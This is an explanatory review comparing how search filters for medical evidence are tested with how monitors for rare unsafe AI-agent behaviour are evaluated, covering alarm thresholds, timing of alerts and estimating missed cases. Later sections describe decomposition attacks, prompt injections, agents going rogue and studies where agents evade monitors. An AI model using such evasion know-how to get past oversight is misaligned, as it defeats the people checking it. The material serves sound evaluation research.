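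Lefebvre and colleagues, whose report for the UK's National Institute for Health Research includes the same review, counted how many of the 18 studies reported each measure. Sixteen reported sensitivity, 13 precision and seven specificity. Only eight gave confidence intervals. From the five studies that didn't report precision, a searcher could see what a filter would find but not how much reading it would take.

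Ten of the 18 studies introduced a new filter, and in all ten the new filter outperformed the older ones. In five of the ten, the developers tested their own filter on the same records they had used to build it, but tested the older filters on records that had not been used to build those filters. The new filters may have been better, but this design would tend to make them look better even if they were not.

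Developers who had no competing filters to outperform seldom used external validation, which is a stricter test. Lefebvre and colleagues examined 23 development studies and found that only nine used it. They also judged the reporting of methods to be generally poor. Some tests were hard to repeat. One group tried to recreate the searches behind 27 reviews of diagnostic tests and succeeded for only six.

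Lefebvre and colleagues searched in 2010 and 2011, so their findings describe an older generation of filters. Current advice is still cautious. Glanville, Askin and colleagues (2026), in guidance for researchers who assess health technologies, recommend rechecking filters' performance for each assessment. They point to published checklists for appraising filters and warn that a filter can become less sensitive as terminology changes. They also cite a review that advised against relying on filters alone to find studies of diagnostic tests, because the filters risked missing relevant studies and did not improve precision.

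### Machine classifiers and language models

Software can now do part of this work by reading titles and abstracts instead of matching keywords. Moberg and Gornitzki tested the Cochrane RCT Classifier, a machine-learning system trained on labelled abstracts, on 1,103 trials from 47 SBU reports. The classifier recognised 1,099 of them, while Cochrane's MEDLINE filter found 1,089. But in the three reviews they reran, the classifier left people an average of 34% more records to read than the filters did. Using the classifier and a filter together found 1,086 of the 1,103 trials and, in two of the three reviews, cut the reading by more than half compared with a filter alone. Their gold standard has the weakness they warn about, because only about a fifth of the trials came from reports whose searches used no filter for study type.

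Tran, Grana Possamai and colleagues (2025) used a stronger reference standard in *Using large language models to directly screen electronic databases*. Two people independently screened the abstracts of all 6,377 PubMed records from September 2024 that matched the word "diabetes", and identified 210 reports of randomised trials. They did not see the software's results. Because people screened every record, a trial that a filter missed could still be counted.

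| Method | Trials found | Records retrieved | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cochrane filter | 209 of 210 | 2,197 | 67.8% | 9.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 210 of 210 | 1,080 | 85.9% | 19.4% |

GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, found one more trial than the filter did. That trial's abstract used the abbreviation "RCT" where the filter required a word like "randomised", and one trial is no basis for preferring the model. The stronger argument for the model is that it halved the reading. It also cost only about $0.0005 per abstract, so screening all 179,000 records that PubMed added that month would have cost around $90. But deciding whether a study is a randomised trial is fairly simple, as Tran and colleagues acknowledge. A review team also has to judge whether the patients, treatments and outcomes fit its question.

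Other researchers have given language models that harder task. Sciurti and colleagues had three small models vote on the records of three published reviews and reported workload savings of 79% to 91%. Lai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing workload saving in LLM-assisted screening*, object to how readers are likely to interpret those figures. The models' sensitivity was between 90.4% and 94.4% when the reference standard was the reviewers' original decisions on titles and abstracts, and 100% when it was the studies the reviewers finally included. Sciurti and colleagues could calculate the second result only because the reviews were already finished. A team starting a new review has no list of included studies, so it must either trust the model's exclusions or check them.

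Lai and colleagues propose a measure that takes the checking into account. If setting up the model costs nothing and every record takes the same time to read, it comes to:

workload saved = share of records excluded × (1 − share of exclusions checked)

For a review on vitamins and COVID-19, Sciurti and colleagues' method gave a saving of 87.4%. Checking a tenth of the excluded records would reduce the saving to about 79%, and checking all of them would eliminate it. Finding no missed studies in that tenth wouldn't prove that the rest were safe to skip unless the sample was large enough.

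A large language model may have been trained on a published review, so *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses* (2026) used four reviews published after its models' training data ended. Across 515 prompts, the Llama and Mistral models averaged 83.6% sensitivity and 36.6% specificity. These averages include poor prompts that nobody would choose. But the prompts with the best F1 scores found only 72.2% of relevant studies while reducing screening by 34.5% to 37.5%, so F1 was a bad way to choose a prompt for a systematic review.

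*Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials* (2026) reports better results from five reviews, two of them still in progress. Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash found at least 90% of the eligible studies in each review and reduced title and abstract screening by 62% to 97%. A third model, Qwen 2.5, found between 77% and 89%. Each review had only 20 to 70 eligible studies, so one missed study in the smallest review lowers sensitivity by five percentage points. In a new review, *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding* (2026), two versions of Llama found 67.5% and 80% of the relevant records in a human-labelled sample. The review team concluded that neither model could safely exclude records on its own.

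Most of these models are now old, a problem that *Batch Size Effects on Mid‐2025 State‐of‐the‐Art Large Language Model Performance* (2026) finds in most published research on screening. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026), a review lead, a team of four trained assistants and several language models, including the newer GPT-5.4, screened the same 1,131 records. The two human workflows and two runs of GPT-5.4 performed almost identically, each keeping 42% to 45% of the records and finding 82% to 83% of the 316 eligible studies.

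On this review, the newer model matched the human screeners, but both fell short of the 90% to 99% sensitivity that developers expect of a filter. Researchers often test these models against human decisions on titles and abstracts, and here the screeners missed about one eligible study in six. The true share could be higher, because the researchers confirmed eligibility only for records that went on to full-text assessment. An eligible study rejected before that stage would not appear among the 316.

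## How does detecting rare unsafe behaviour differ from retrieving relevant documents?

An AI company can run a sensitive monitor over its traffic and have people read the alerts, much as a literature searcher runs a sensitive filter over a large database and reads the results. In both cases software reduces the amount of material to read, people make the final decision, and the arithmetic is the same.

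Some monitoring work closely resembles document retrieval. An investigator who searches last month's logs for accounts linked to a known fraud has a fixed collection, can reread any session, and can rerun the search with better terms if the first attempt misses something. Almost everything searchers have learned about testing filters applies to that investigator. Less of it applies to a monitor that must judge live sessions in time for someone to step in, especially if some users are trying to avoid detection.

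### Rarity, definitions and the cost of a miss

The reviews that the health-evidence.ca team wanted were almost as rare in MEDLINE as harmful sessions are in the running example, so rarity alone doesn't separate the two tasks. But searchers can add terms for their topic, so relevant records are usually much more common by the time screening starts. In the scoping review that tested GPT-5.4, 316 of 1,131 records were eligible. A monitor has no equally simple way to narrow the traffic first, because harmful sessions can be about almost anything.

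Searchers can also collect a hundred known trials from past reviews, while confirmed cases of agents misbehaving are scarce. For *StepShield*, Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) built a test from 9,429 coding-agent runs written by language models. The runs were based on 127 patterns of real incidents, and were generated partly because genuine cases are too rare for statistical evaluation. Agents go rogue in 8.1% of the runs in the main test set. The researchers call this rate realistic and argue that it is conservative because other sources report higher failure rates, but one of those sources is AgentHarm, a benchmark that gives agents openly malicious tasks.

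At a base rate of 8.1%, the monitor in the running example would have a precision of 89% instead of 0.89%. Because precision changes so much with the base rate, it is not safe to quote a monitor's precision or number needed to read straight from the test, as searchers do, although it is safe to follow them in measuring sensitivity.

It is also harder to say what counts as unsafe behaviour than what counts as a relevant document. A reader can usually tell from a trial's report whether it assigned patients at random. But Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) point out in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* that nobody can list every harmful intention in advance. Any written policy is therefore incomplete, and they expect benchmark scores to overstate real safety. They also asked a language model to find the first concretely harmful action in each of 1,164 recorded sessions that pursued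 a harmful goal, and it found none in 105 of them.

AI developers can write down their definition of harm before they start labelling, as systematic reviewers do with eligibility criteria before screening, but the resulting labels may be harder for others to reuse. A gold-standard set of randomised trials is useful to almost anyone searching for randomised trials, while a set of "harmful sessions" labelled under one company's policy may be a poor test of a monitor that enforces another company's policy.

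The consequences of a miss also differ. If a review misses one of 40 trials, the combined result may barely change, and the reviewers can add the trial at the next update. But one missed harmful session out of 100 can do more damage than the other 99 together. Aiming for high sensitivity still makes sense, but a fixed minimum such as 90% or 95% is much less meaningful for monitors than for reviews. If a monitor is tested on 90 spam campaigns and ten attempts at something far worse, its sensitivity is 90% whether it misses all ten of the worse attempts or ten of the spam campaigns. Evaluators can distinguish these results only by reporting sensitivity separately for the most serious harms.

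### False alarms accumulate over a session

A search filter judges each record once, with the whole title and abstract in front of it. A live monitor judges an unfinished session repeatedly as it grows, and every judgement is another chance of a false alarm. If the monitor wrongly flags a share f of harmless steps, and its errors are independent, then over n steps:

share of safe sessions flagged = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

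With a false-positive rate of 0.1% per step, the monitor flags 9.5% of safe 100-step sessions. In the running example, that would be about 95,000 false alerts a day, even though 0.1% is a tenth of the original monitor's 1%. At 1,000 steps per session, the share of safe sessions flagged rises to 63%.

Because errors tend to cluster within a session, the real share after 100 steps is probably below 9.5% and could be as low as 0.1%.

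Short test sessions hide how false alarms accumulate. Runs in StepShield average about 13 steps, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per step gives only a 1.3% chance of a false alarm per run. *StepSafe* (2026), which also scores monitors on their timing, reports that the sessions in its benchmarks are short too, with few agent actions before the harmful one. A developer who tests a monitor on such sessions and then runs it on agents that work for hours should expect many more false alarms per session than in testing.

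The remedy is to set the threshold for whole sessions instead of single steps. The method in *E-valuator* (2025) records each safe session's highest suspicion score and sets the threshold from those maximums. This limits false alarms across the whole session, however long it runs, provided that the sessions used to set the threshold resemble the real ones.

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, apply the same idea to a simpler monitor. After each step, a model gives the session so far a safety score, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the score drops below a fixed threshold. To choose the threshold, the operator takes n safe sessions with known labels and works out R, the share of them in which a given threshold would raise any alarm. The operator then picks the highest threshold, which is the one that catches most, that satisfies:

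n / (n + 1) × R + 1 / (n + 1) ≤ ε

Here ε is the largest acceptable chance of any alarm during a safe session. With 1,000 safe sessions and a limit of 1%, the monitor may raise alarms in at most nine of them at the chosen threshold. Because of the second term, stricter limits require more labelled safe sessions. At a false-positive rate of about 0.01%, roughly half of the alerts in the running example would be true, but guaranteeing that rate takes at least 9,999 labelled safe sessions, even if the monitor raises no alarm in any of them.

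The formula keeps the false-alarm rate below ε on average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn, so an unlucky set can still give a threshold that is too loose. Schirmer and colleagues also describe a stricter version that replaces R with an upper confidence bound. The limit then holds with a chosen probability, but the monitor detects less unsafe behaviour.

Both versions assume that the labelled sessions come from the same distribution as the sessions the monitor will be used on. Neither measures sensitivity, so a monitor with useless scores could satisfy the formula and still detect almost no unsafe behaviour.

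Schirmer and colleagues tested the simple monitor on wrong answers to maths problems and on harmful conversations. Its false-alarm rate stayed within its limit on every dataset, whereas one version of the more complex E-valuator exceeded its limits of 5% and 10% on maths answers from Mistral-7B, a small language model. The simple monitor's sensitivity depended on the quality of the scores. It was close to 100% on FineHarm, a set of single exchanges for which the scoring model had been specially trained, but stayed below 80% on a set of attempts by human testers to make a model misbehave, where the scores came from a general-purpose safety classifier. On the maths problems, the simple monitor typically raised its alarm about halfway through a wrong answer, earlier than E-valuator, but E-valuator caught more of the wrong answers.

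These tests support the method, but not at the low false-alarm rates needed to detect rare harm. The lowest limit that Schirmer and colleagues report is 5%, which would allow about 50,000 false alerts a day in the running example. They also show how to limit missed detections instead, but a single threshold can't keep both error rates below any limits we choose. When they set a low limit on misses in the maths test, the false-alarm rate was high.

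Traffic also changes after the operator has set the threshold, and checking for these changes involves repeated testing too. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats this as change-point detection, in which the operator raises an alarm as soon as a running statistic crosses a limit. A stricter limit gives fewer false alarms but delays the detection of real changes. Repeated testing without correction can produce many false alarms. *Who Drifted* (2026) reports tests of several methods for detecting changes in an AI system or in the model that grades it. A standard statistical test, rerun as data arrived and not corrected for the reruns, raised an alarm in 75% of the streams from one dataset and 67% from another, although nothing in those streams had changed. A method designed for continuous checking raised false alarms in about 3%.

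### When an alert comes at the wrong time

Searchers count a relevant document as found no matter when they find it, but this convention fails for a monitor whose job is to stop harm. A reviewer who finds a trial late can still add it to the review. If an alert arrives after an agent has sent stolen data to an outsider, the company can ban the account and warn the victims, but it can't recall the data. An alert that comes before anything harmful has happened may interrupt legitimate work.

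StepShield shows that the convention can hide poor timing. Felicia and colleagues marked the step where each agent first went rogue, and counted an alert as timely if it came at that step or up to three steps later. A rule-based monitor with 847 patterns flagged 86% of the rogue runs, but only 23% of those flags were timely, about the same as with random timing (24%). It therefore gave a timely alert in roughly 20% of all rogue runs. More than three quarters of its alerts came before the agent had done anything wrong. The best detector in the study, which assessed meaning instead of matching patterns, gave a timely alert in 89% of the runs it flagged.

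Those early alerts count as successes in an ordinary sensitivity figure because the runs turned out to be rogue. But a rule that fires on harmless code will also fire on harmless runs, so most of that 86% was probably luck.

### The Oxford misuse-monitoring benchmark

Pramod and colleagues, at the University of Oxford, built the most detailed test of timing so far. It contains about 6,200 recorded sessions, or traces, in which an AI agent deals with a user and with tools such as email and web search. The traces cover two kinds of misuse:

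- In a *decomposition attack*, a user splits a harmful goal into requests that each look innocent. There are 582 harmful traces of this kind, 583 harmless ones for comparison, and another 582 harmful ones with unrelated harmless requests mixed in.
- In a *prompt injection*, a tool result such as an email contains a malicious instruction. There are 2,828 of these traces. The agent obeys the instruction in 1,881 of them and ignores it in 947.

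The remaining 1,644 traces are controls in which the agent refuses a harmful request.

Each harmful trace has a *harm window*, which opens when the agent first commits to a harmful action and closes when it carries out the overall goal. In one trace, the agent drafts a fraudulent email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, collects the passwords that come back, and mails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. The window runs from message 25 to message 68. A monitor gets credit only if its *first* flag falls in the window, because in real use that flag would end the session. The median window is ten messages long for decomposition attacks and two for injections.

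The team tested 17 monitor configurations, which differed in how much of the session the monitor read and what it had to judge. For each one they reported the AUC, which is the chance that the monitor scores a random harmful trace above a random harmless one. They also reported the share of harmful traces flagged, and the share with the first flag in the window, at thresholds that flagged at most 10% of harmless traces. These are the results on decomposition attacks for four configurations, all running on Google's Gemma 4 model:

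| What the monitor judges | AUC | Flagged | First flag in window | In window, held-out threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's action, from the current message alone | 0.90 | 78% | 33% | 33% |
| The overall intent of the session so far ("sequential") | 0.96 | 96% | 17% | 4% |
| The agent's latest action, given the session so far | 0.95 | 94% | 43% | 21% |
| Suspicious quotations that a first pass picked out | 0.95 | 93% | 50% | 38% |

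The sequential monitor has the highest AUC and sensitivity in the table, but it is by far the worst at identifying when the harm begins. Choosing a monitor on AUC and sensitivity alone would miss this weakness.

The last column matters because the figures in the two columns before it are optimistic. Pramod and colleagues chose the best threshold separately for each measure, using the same harmless traces on which they then measured false positives, so a single threshold may not achieve both the 96% and the 17%. In a second analysis, they fixed one threshold in advance using 58 set-aside harmless traces. The sequential monitor still flagged 94% of the harmful traces, but its first flag fell within the window in only 4%, with 89% flagged early and 1% late. Across the ten configurations that could meet the 10% limit, the share first flagged within the window fell by about 12 percentage points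 on average, while sensitivity hardly changed.

Lowering the threshold never lowers sensitivity, but it can worsen timing by moving the first flag from inside the window to before it. An evaluator who picks the threshold after seeing the sessions can choose one that happens to put the first flags inside the window, whereas an operator has to choose beforehand.

Most of the sequential monitor's timing errors come from flagging the user's request, one message before the agent agrees to it. When the team counted only scores on the agent's own messages, the monitor's share in the window rose from 17% to 41%. They also inspected 21 early flags from three configurations. Eighteen were on preparation, such as drafting a fraudulent message, which their labelling rules don't count as harm. Two were on steps that were already harmful, so the labels were late, and one was a mistake. Many companies would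 want an alert while a fraudulent email was still a draft. The 4% and 17% therefore understate how often the monitor is useful, but they do show that it can't pinpoint harmful actions.

Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found the same tendency a month earlier in *PASTABench*. Their benchmark labels both ends of a window that opens at the first visible sign of danger and closes just before the harm becomes irreversible, although Pramod and colleagues believed no earlier benchmark had done this. On its 1,139 synthetic sessions, 16 language models interrupted too early in 47% of cases on average and too late in 0.4%. The best model, GPT-4o, stopped the session inside the window and named the right type of risk in 41% of cases, but it had also produced the first draft of the labels, which may have helped it. Every session contains a hazard, so the results don't measure how often the models would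 interrupt a safe one.

On prompt injections, the sequential monitor did barely better than chance, with an AUC of 0.52. Every threshold that flagged anything flagged at least 63% of the harmless traces. All the injection traces contain the malicious instruction, including those in which the agent ignores it, so a monitor that judges the conversation as a whole rates nearly all of them as suspicious. Asking the monitor about the agent's latest action instead raised the AUC to 0.985 and put 95% of first flags in the window. A search filter produces a similar false positive when it retrieves an article that mentions randomised trials but doesn't report one.

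The refused-request controls test the same weakness in decomposition attacks. Each control copies a harmful trace up to some point and then has the agent refuse. When the agent refused at the first harmful step, the sequential monitor on Gemma 4 flagged 95% of the controls and gave the refusal an average suspicion score of 9.3 out of 10. The monitor that judged the agent's latest action flagged 47%, and the one that read only the current message flagged 28%. All three used thresholds that flagged at most 10% of ordinary harmless traces.

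When a monitor flags a harmful request that the agent refused, Pramod and colleagues count the flag as a false positive because the agent did no harm. A company that wants to find malicious users could reasonably count it as a true positive, since the user was asking for help with a crime. The two definitions give very different false-positive rates for the same monitor, so a developer whose agents refuse many harmful requests needs to choose one before measuring the rate.

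The 10% limit is very loose. In the running example it would mean about 100,000 false alerts a day, or more than 1,000 for each harmful session caught. Pramod and colleagues chose it because most configurations could meet it. At a 2% limit, five of the six main combinations of monitor and attack type on Gemma 4 had no usable threshold, because the monitors gave the maximum score to more than 2% of harmless traces. No threshold can separate those traces from harmful ones that also score the maximum.

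All the traces are synthetic. Gemma 4 wrote the agent's side of the decomposition attacks, completed the injection traces from the opening parts of older recorded runs, and made up the tool results. In the decomposition attacks it could also see the attacker's goal, so it may have left clues that real sessions wouldn't contain. Two checks on 50 traces each found no sign that the sequential monitor relied on such clues. Language models also labelled the message where harm began in the decomposition attacks, and a second model chose exactly the same message in only 27 of 40 traces.

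Gemma 4 both wrote the traces and monitored them for the table, which could have inflated its results. But the pattern held for other models. On the simpler decomposition traces, a sequential monitor running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 97% of traces and raised its first flag within the window in 30%. The ranking of monitors and the gap between flagging and timing therefore seem fairly reliable, but the exact percentages are weaker evidence about real traffic.

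### Fixed tests and people who adapt

Most researchers who publish clinical trials want people to find their work, and they don't try to hide it from search filters. When a filter misses a trial, the cause is usually an unusual word or a missing label. Searchers recheck their filters because terminology changes over time, but those changes aren't attempts to evade the filters.

Some people who misuse AI systems change what they do in response to detection. Suppose the monitor in the running example always catches nine kinds of harmful request and always misses a tenth kind, and that all ten are equally frequent. Its sensitivity is 90%. If the people making the other nine kinds of request switch to the tenth, sensitivity falls towards zero even though the monitor hasn't changed. The 90% was correct for the original mix of requests, but the monitor caused that mix to change.

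A company can slow this down by banning the accounts it catches, since most people will need several attempts to find the gap, but it can't assume that they will never find it.

Pramod and colleagues ran a limited test of adaptation, in which a language model reworded traces that a monitor had flagged but could not change what the agent did. With up to five attempts at each, at most five of 40 traces got past the monitor with their harmful content intact. Evasion was more common in two other studies that they cite, in which the agent itself was the adversary and could plan its actions around the monitor. In SLEIGHT-Bench, by Najt and colleagues, a monitor running on Claude Opus 4.6 missed 20 of the 40 attacks in all ten trials, at a false-positive rate of 1%. Hills and colleagues found evasion rates of 65% or more.

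These results come from different monitors, tasks and false-positive rates, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of adaptation alone. But Pramod and colleagues also attribute it to the adversary's freedom, and they say they can't tell from their fixed traces where a live attacker would fall between the two extremes.

It is still worth validating a monitor on cases its developers haven't seen, as searchers do with filters, because a monitor that fails on new but ordinary cases is unlikely to do better against determined people. But passing such a test is weaker evidence for a monitor than for a filter, because it shows sensitivity only to the kinds of misuse in the test, by people who weren't adapting to that monitor. Estimating sensitivity to people who do adapt requires testers who can see when an attempt has failed and try again, and even then the estimate applies only to the level of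 effort and skill those testers used.

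## How can an evaluation count the cases the detector missed?

Suppose the company in the running example has people read all 10,089 alerts the monitor raises in a day. They find 90 harmful sessions, which confirms the monitor's precision of 0.89%. But they can't work out its sensitivity, because that depends on how many harmful sessions the monitor missed, and nobody has read the unflagged sessions. The alerts would be the same whether the monitor had missed 10 harmful sessions (90% sensitivity) or 910 (9% sensitivity).

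Missed cases produce no alerts, so an evaluator has to search the 989,911 unflagged sessions, of which about one in 99,000 is harmful, or find known harmful cases some other way.

### Blair and Maron's study

People who see only what a search returned can badly misjudge what it missed. Blair and Maron (1985) tested STAIRS, an IBM full-text search system, in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*. The database held just under 40,000 documents, or about 350,000 pages, for the defence of a large corporate lawsuit.

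The two lawyers leading the defence wrote 51 requests for information, and two paralegals who knew the case turned them into searches. The lawyers graded the retrieved documents and could ask for as many further searches as they liked. They had said they needed at least 75% of the relevant documents, and work on a request ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that the results met this standard.

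Blair and Maron then looked for relevant documents that the searches had missed. For most requests, less than 2% of the database was relevant, so a random sample of everything would have had to be very large. They instead drew random samples from parts of the unretrieved collection that they expected to be rich in relevant documents. The lawyers graded the samples without knowing they weren't search results.

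Eleven of the requests served to check the sampling method. On the other 40, average precision was 79% and average sensitivity was 20%. Only one search reached the 75% sensitivity that the lawyers thought they were getting. The 20% is an upper limit, apart from sampling error, because the samples didn't cover any relevant documents elsewhere in the database.

The searches failed mainly because people wrote about the same thing in different words. To find documents about an accident, the paralegals searched for "accident", but people who may have been to blame called it an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". For another request, the paralegals used three key terms, and Blair and Maron later found 26 more that led to relevant documents.

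The lawyers had little reason to suspect any of this, since most of what they saw was relevant. Blair and Maron wondered whether the lawyers had confused precision with sensitivity. Searches that the lawyers accepted at the first attempt had higher average precision (85.4%), but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

Anyone who reads only a detector's alerts can make the same mistake as the lawyers, although a 1985 test of keyword search is weak evidence about the sensitivity of current detectors. Checking for this mistake is also expensive. The 1985 study took eight people six months and cost almost half a million dollars.

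### Verification bias

Medical researchers have a similar problem when the test that settles a diagnosis is invasive. Doctors send most patients with a positive scan for a biopsy but few of those with a negative one. If researchers calculate sensitivity from the biopsied patients alone, they leave out most of the cases the scan missed, an error called verification bias.

Take an invented group of 1,000 patients:

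| Scan result | Biopsy finds disease | Biopsy finds none | No biopsy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Positive (200)** | 120 | 80 | 0 |
| **Negative (800)** | 8 | 72 | 720 |

Among the biopsied patients, the scan detected 120 of 128 cases, a sensitivity of 94%, and was negative for 72 of 152 healthy patients, a specificity of 47%. Both figures are wrong for the whole group because they exclude 720 patients with negative scans who were not biopsied.

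Begg and Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. It applies the disease rate among biopsied patients to everyone with the same scan result. Of the 80 biopsied patients with negative scans, 10% had the disease, so about 80 of all 800 probably did. The scan therefore caught 120 of about 200 cases, and its sensitivity was 60%. Specificity rises to 720 / 800, or 90%. In general:

sensitivity = A × a / (A × a + U × u)

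Here A is the number of flagged items and a is the share of checked flagged items that are true cases. U and u are the same quantities for unflagged items.

The correction assumes that, among patients with the same scan result, those who had a biopsy were as likely to be ill as those who didn't. If doctors chose to biopsy patients with negative scans because of worrying symptoms, 10% is too high an estimate for the patients who had no biopsy, and the corrected sensitivity is too low. Researchers who recorded the symptoms can make the correction separately for patients with and without them.

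An AI company that reviews unflagged sessions only when someone complains has the same problem, because sessions that draw complaints are more likely than other unflagged sessions to be harmful. If it never reviews unflagged sessions, it has no value for u and can't make the correction.

### Random samples and the rule of three

The simplest way to estimate u is to read a random sample of the unflagged items. Lawyers who use software to sort documents for a lawsuit call this an elusion test. Elusion is the share of unflagged items that are relevant.

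When true cases are rare, elusion is low even for a useless detector. In the running example, it is 0.001% with the monitor and would be 0.01% without it. For most of the requests in Blair and Maron's study, a search that returned nothing would have had an elusion below 2%. Evaluators therefore need to convert elusion into a number of missed cases and compare that number with the number found.

Suppose the company reads 5% of the unflagged sessions, or about 49,500. At half a minute each, this takes about 412 hours, roughly five times as long as reading the alerts. On average, the sample contains 0.5 of the ten missed sessions, and the chance that it contains none of them is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

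Finding none doesn't show that there are none. If a share r of items are true cases, the chance that a random sample of n items contains none is (1 − r)ⁿ, or approximately e^(−rn). This falls to 5% when rn is about 3. After finding nothing, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that:

r ≤ 3 / n

This is called the rule of three. With a sample of 49,500, the rule gives an upper limit of 60 misses among all 989,911 unflagged sessions. The monitor caught 90 harmful sessions, so the data show only that its sensitivity is at least 90 / (90 + 60), or about 60%, although its true sensitivity is 90%.

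There is also a 32% chance that the sample contains exactly one missed session. That session would represent 20 missed sessions, and the company would estimate sensitivity at 90 / 110, or 82%.

Pooling the results of several days makes the estimate more precise. Over 20 days, the monitor would miss about 200 harmful sessions, and the daily 5% samples would contain about ten of them. If they contained exactly ten, the company would estimate sensitivity at 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 83% to 95%. But people would have to read 990,000 sessions, which would take one person about four years of work at half a minute per session.

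These calculations assume that readers recognise every missed case they see. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, allow for readers who don't. They built scanners, language models that look for flaws in tests of AI agents by reading transcripts of the agents taking them. To show with 95% confidence that a flaw affects less than 5% of a test's transcripts, a reader who recognises every case must check 59 transcripts without finding the flaw, while a reader who recognises only half must check 119. They also give 99 and 199 for a limit of 2.5%, but those numbers fit a limit of 3%, and the correct ones are 119 and 239. In the running example, if readers recognised only half of the harmful sessions in the sample and found none, there could still be up to 120 misses, and sensitivity could be as low as 43%.

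The rule of three also limits what a developer can claim about false alarms. If a monitor raises none on 1,000 harmless sessions, its false-positive rate is probably below 0.3%. In the running example, a rate of 0.3% would mean about 3,000 false alerts a day and a precision of 2.9%. A developer needs 30,000 harmless sessions without a false alarm to claim a rate below 0.01%, and 300,000 to claim one below 0.001%. The 30,000 sessions are three times what Schirmer and colleagues' formula requires, because their basic guarantee holds only on average, while the rule of three gives 95% confidence.

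The test sessions must also be independent. If a developer generates 30,000 sessions from 50 scripts, and sessions from the same script are nearly identical, the test may be little more informative than one with 50 sessions.

### Reading more where misses are likely

Evaluators can find more true cases with the same amount of reading if they sample some groups more heavily than others, but they then have to weight the results. If they read 25 of 100 flagged transcripts and 25 of 1,000 unflagged ones, each flagged transcript they read stands for four and each unflagged one for 40. With just these two groups, the weighted sensitivity equals the sensitivity from Begg and Greenes's correction.

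Mohl and colleagues used this method to test their scanners. For each benchmark, they aimed to have people grade 25 transcripts that a scanner had flagged and 25 that it hadn't. The results for scanners running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 show how much the weighting matters:

| Flaw in the test | Confirmed cases flagged | Unweighted sensitivity | Weighted sensitivity | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
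| The agent can get at the answer | 52 of 62 | 84% | 70% | 58–84% |
| The required answer format is unclear | 14 of 20 | 70% | 25% | 13–51% |
| The agent can guess the answer | 18 of 19 | 95% | 93% | 80–100% |
| The agent's tools don't work | 9 of 10 | 90% | 74% | 42–100% |

For unclear answer formats, the scanner caught 14 of the 20 known cases, a sensitivity of 70%. Weighting lowers the estimate to 25% because the six missed cases represent many more among transcripts that nobody read. The unweighted figure is probably nearly three times the scanner's true sensitivity. However, the weighted estimates are imprecise because each is based on so few misses. Mohl and colleagues wanted about 100 confirmed cases, the number that Sampson and colleagues recommend for testing a search filter, but found between 10 and 62.

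The graders could also see the scanners' output, unlike Blair and Maron's lawyers, who didn't know which documents the searches had found. Seeing the output may have biased the graders towards agreeing with the scanners and so hidden some misses.

When a detector gives scores, evaluators can concentrate on items just below the threshold. OpenAI describes a tool with a related aim, LASER, which combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to pick out high-value data for safety evaluations. But a sample that works well for finding missed cases can be poor evidence that few remain.

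Suppose eight of the monitor's ten misses are among the 50,000 sessions just below the threshold, and the other two are among the remaining 940,000. If people read 45,000 sessions from the first group and 4,500 from the second, they will find about seven misses on average, compared with 0.5 in the simple random sample. But each session they read in the second group represents 209. If they find no misses there, the rule of three still gives an upper limit of about 630 for that group. If they find one, the estimate for the group will be 209 when the true number is two. The company would learn a lot about misses just below the threshold, but much less about harmful sessions with lower scores.

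### Comparing two ways of finding cases

An evaluation can use capture-recapture to estimate how many cases the detector missed, if there is a second way of finding true cases. Ecologists use this method to estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them, and counting how many fish in a second catch carry the mark.

Suppose that outside reports lead the company to 40 harmful sessions, and that the monitor had flagged 36 of them. If the reports are a fair sample of harmful sessions, the monitor's sensitivity is about 36 / 40, or 90%. It found 90 harmful sessions in all, so the estimated total is:

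90 × 40 / 36 = 100

This approach doesn't require reading a random sample of unflagged sessions, but the two methods must be independent, which they rarely are. Crude attempts at fraud, for example, are easier for both a monitor and a victim to notice. If both methods tended to find the crude cases, the company could get the same counts with 150 harmful sessions, and the monitor's real sensitivity would be 60%. Relative recall is too high for the same reason when reviewers' other search methods miss the same studies as the filter.

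Dependence can also make the estimate too low. If the monitor stops the sessions it flags, those sessions harm no one who could report them, so most reports come from sessions the monitor missed.

With a third method, evaluators can estimate some of this dependence, but they still cannot find harmful sessions that every method is bound to miss, however many methods they add.

### Planting known cases

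Evaluators can measure sensitivity without searching for missed cases by inserting known harmful sessions into the traffic. If they insert 100 and the monitor flags 90, its sensitivity to those sessions is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 82% to 95%. If one real session in 10,000 is harmful, people would have to read about a million randomly chosen sessions to find 100 harmful ones.

Planting cases gives precise estimates with little effort, but it assumes the planted cases are as hard to detect as real ones. Mohl and colleagues found this hard to achieve. They had few real examples when developing their scanners, so they altered tests to create flaws, for instance by giving an agent the answer. The agents often ignored the answer and did the work honestly, so the transcripts showed little sign of a flaw. When the researchers told agents to reveal that they had the answer, the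 scanners flagged nearly every case, but those transcripts were much less realistic. Mohl and colleagues used the planted cases only for development and left them out of their performance figures.

Sessions planted in a company's traffic are likely to be too easy to detect, because their writers can imitate only the kinds of misuse they know about. They are therefore better evidence that a monitor misses a known kind of harm than that it misses little overall. Evaluators can also plant known cases in the samples that human readers review, to measure how often the readers miss them.

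### Estimating how often a model misbehaves

Some researchers estimate how often a model produces harmful output rather than look for misses in its traffic. Sampling directly from the model takes a great many outputs. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) puts the number at about a million for an event with a probability near one in 100,000, enough to see it about ten times.

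Finding a prompt that makes the model misbehave isn't enough either, because finding one failure is different from estimating its probability (*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, 2026).

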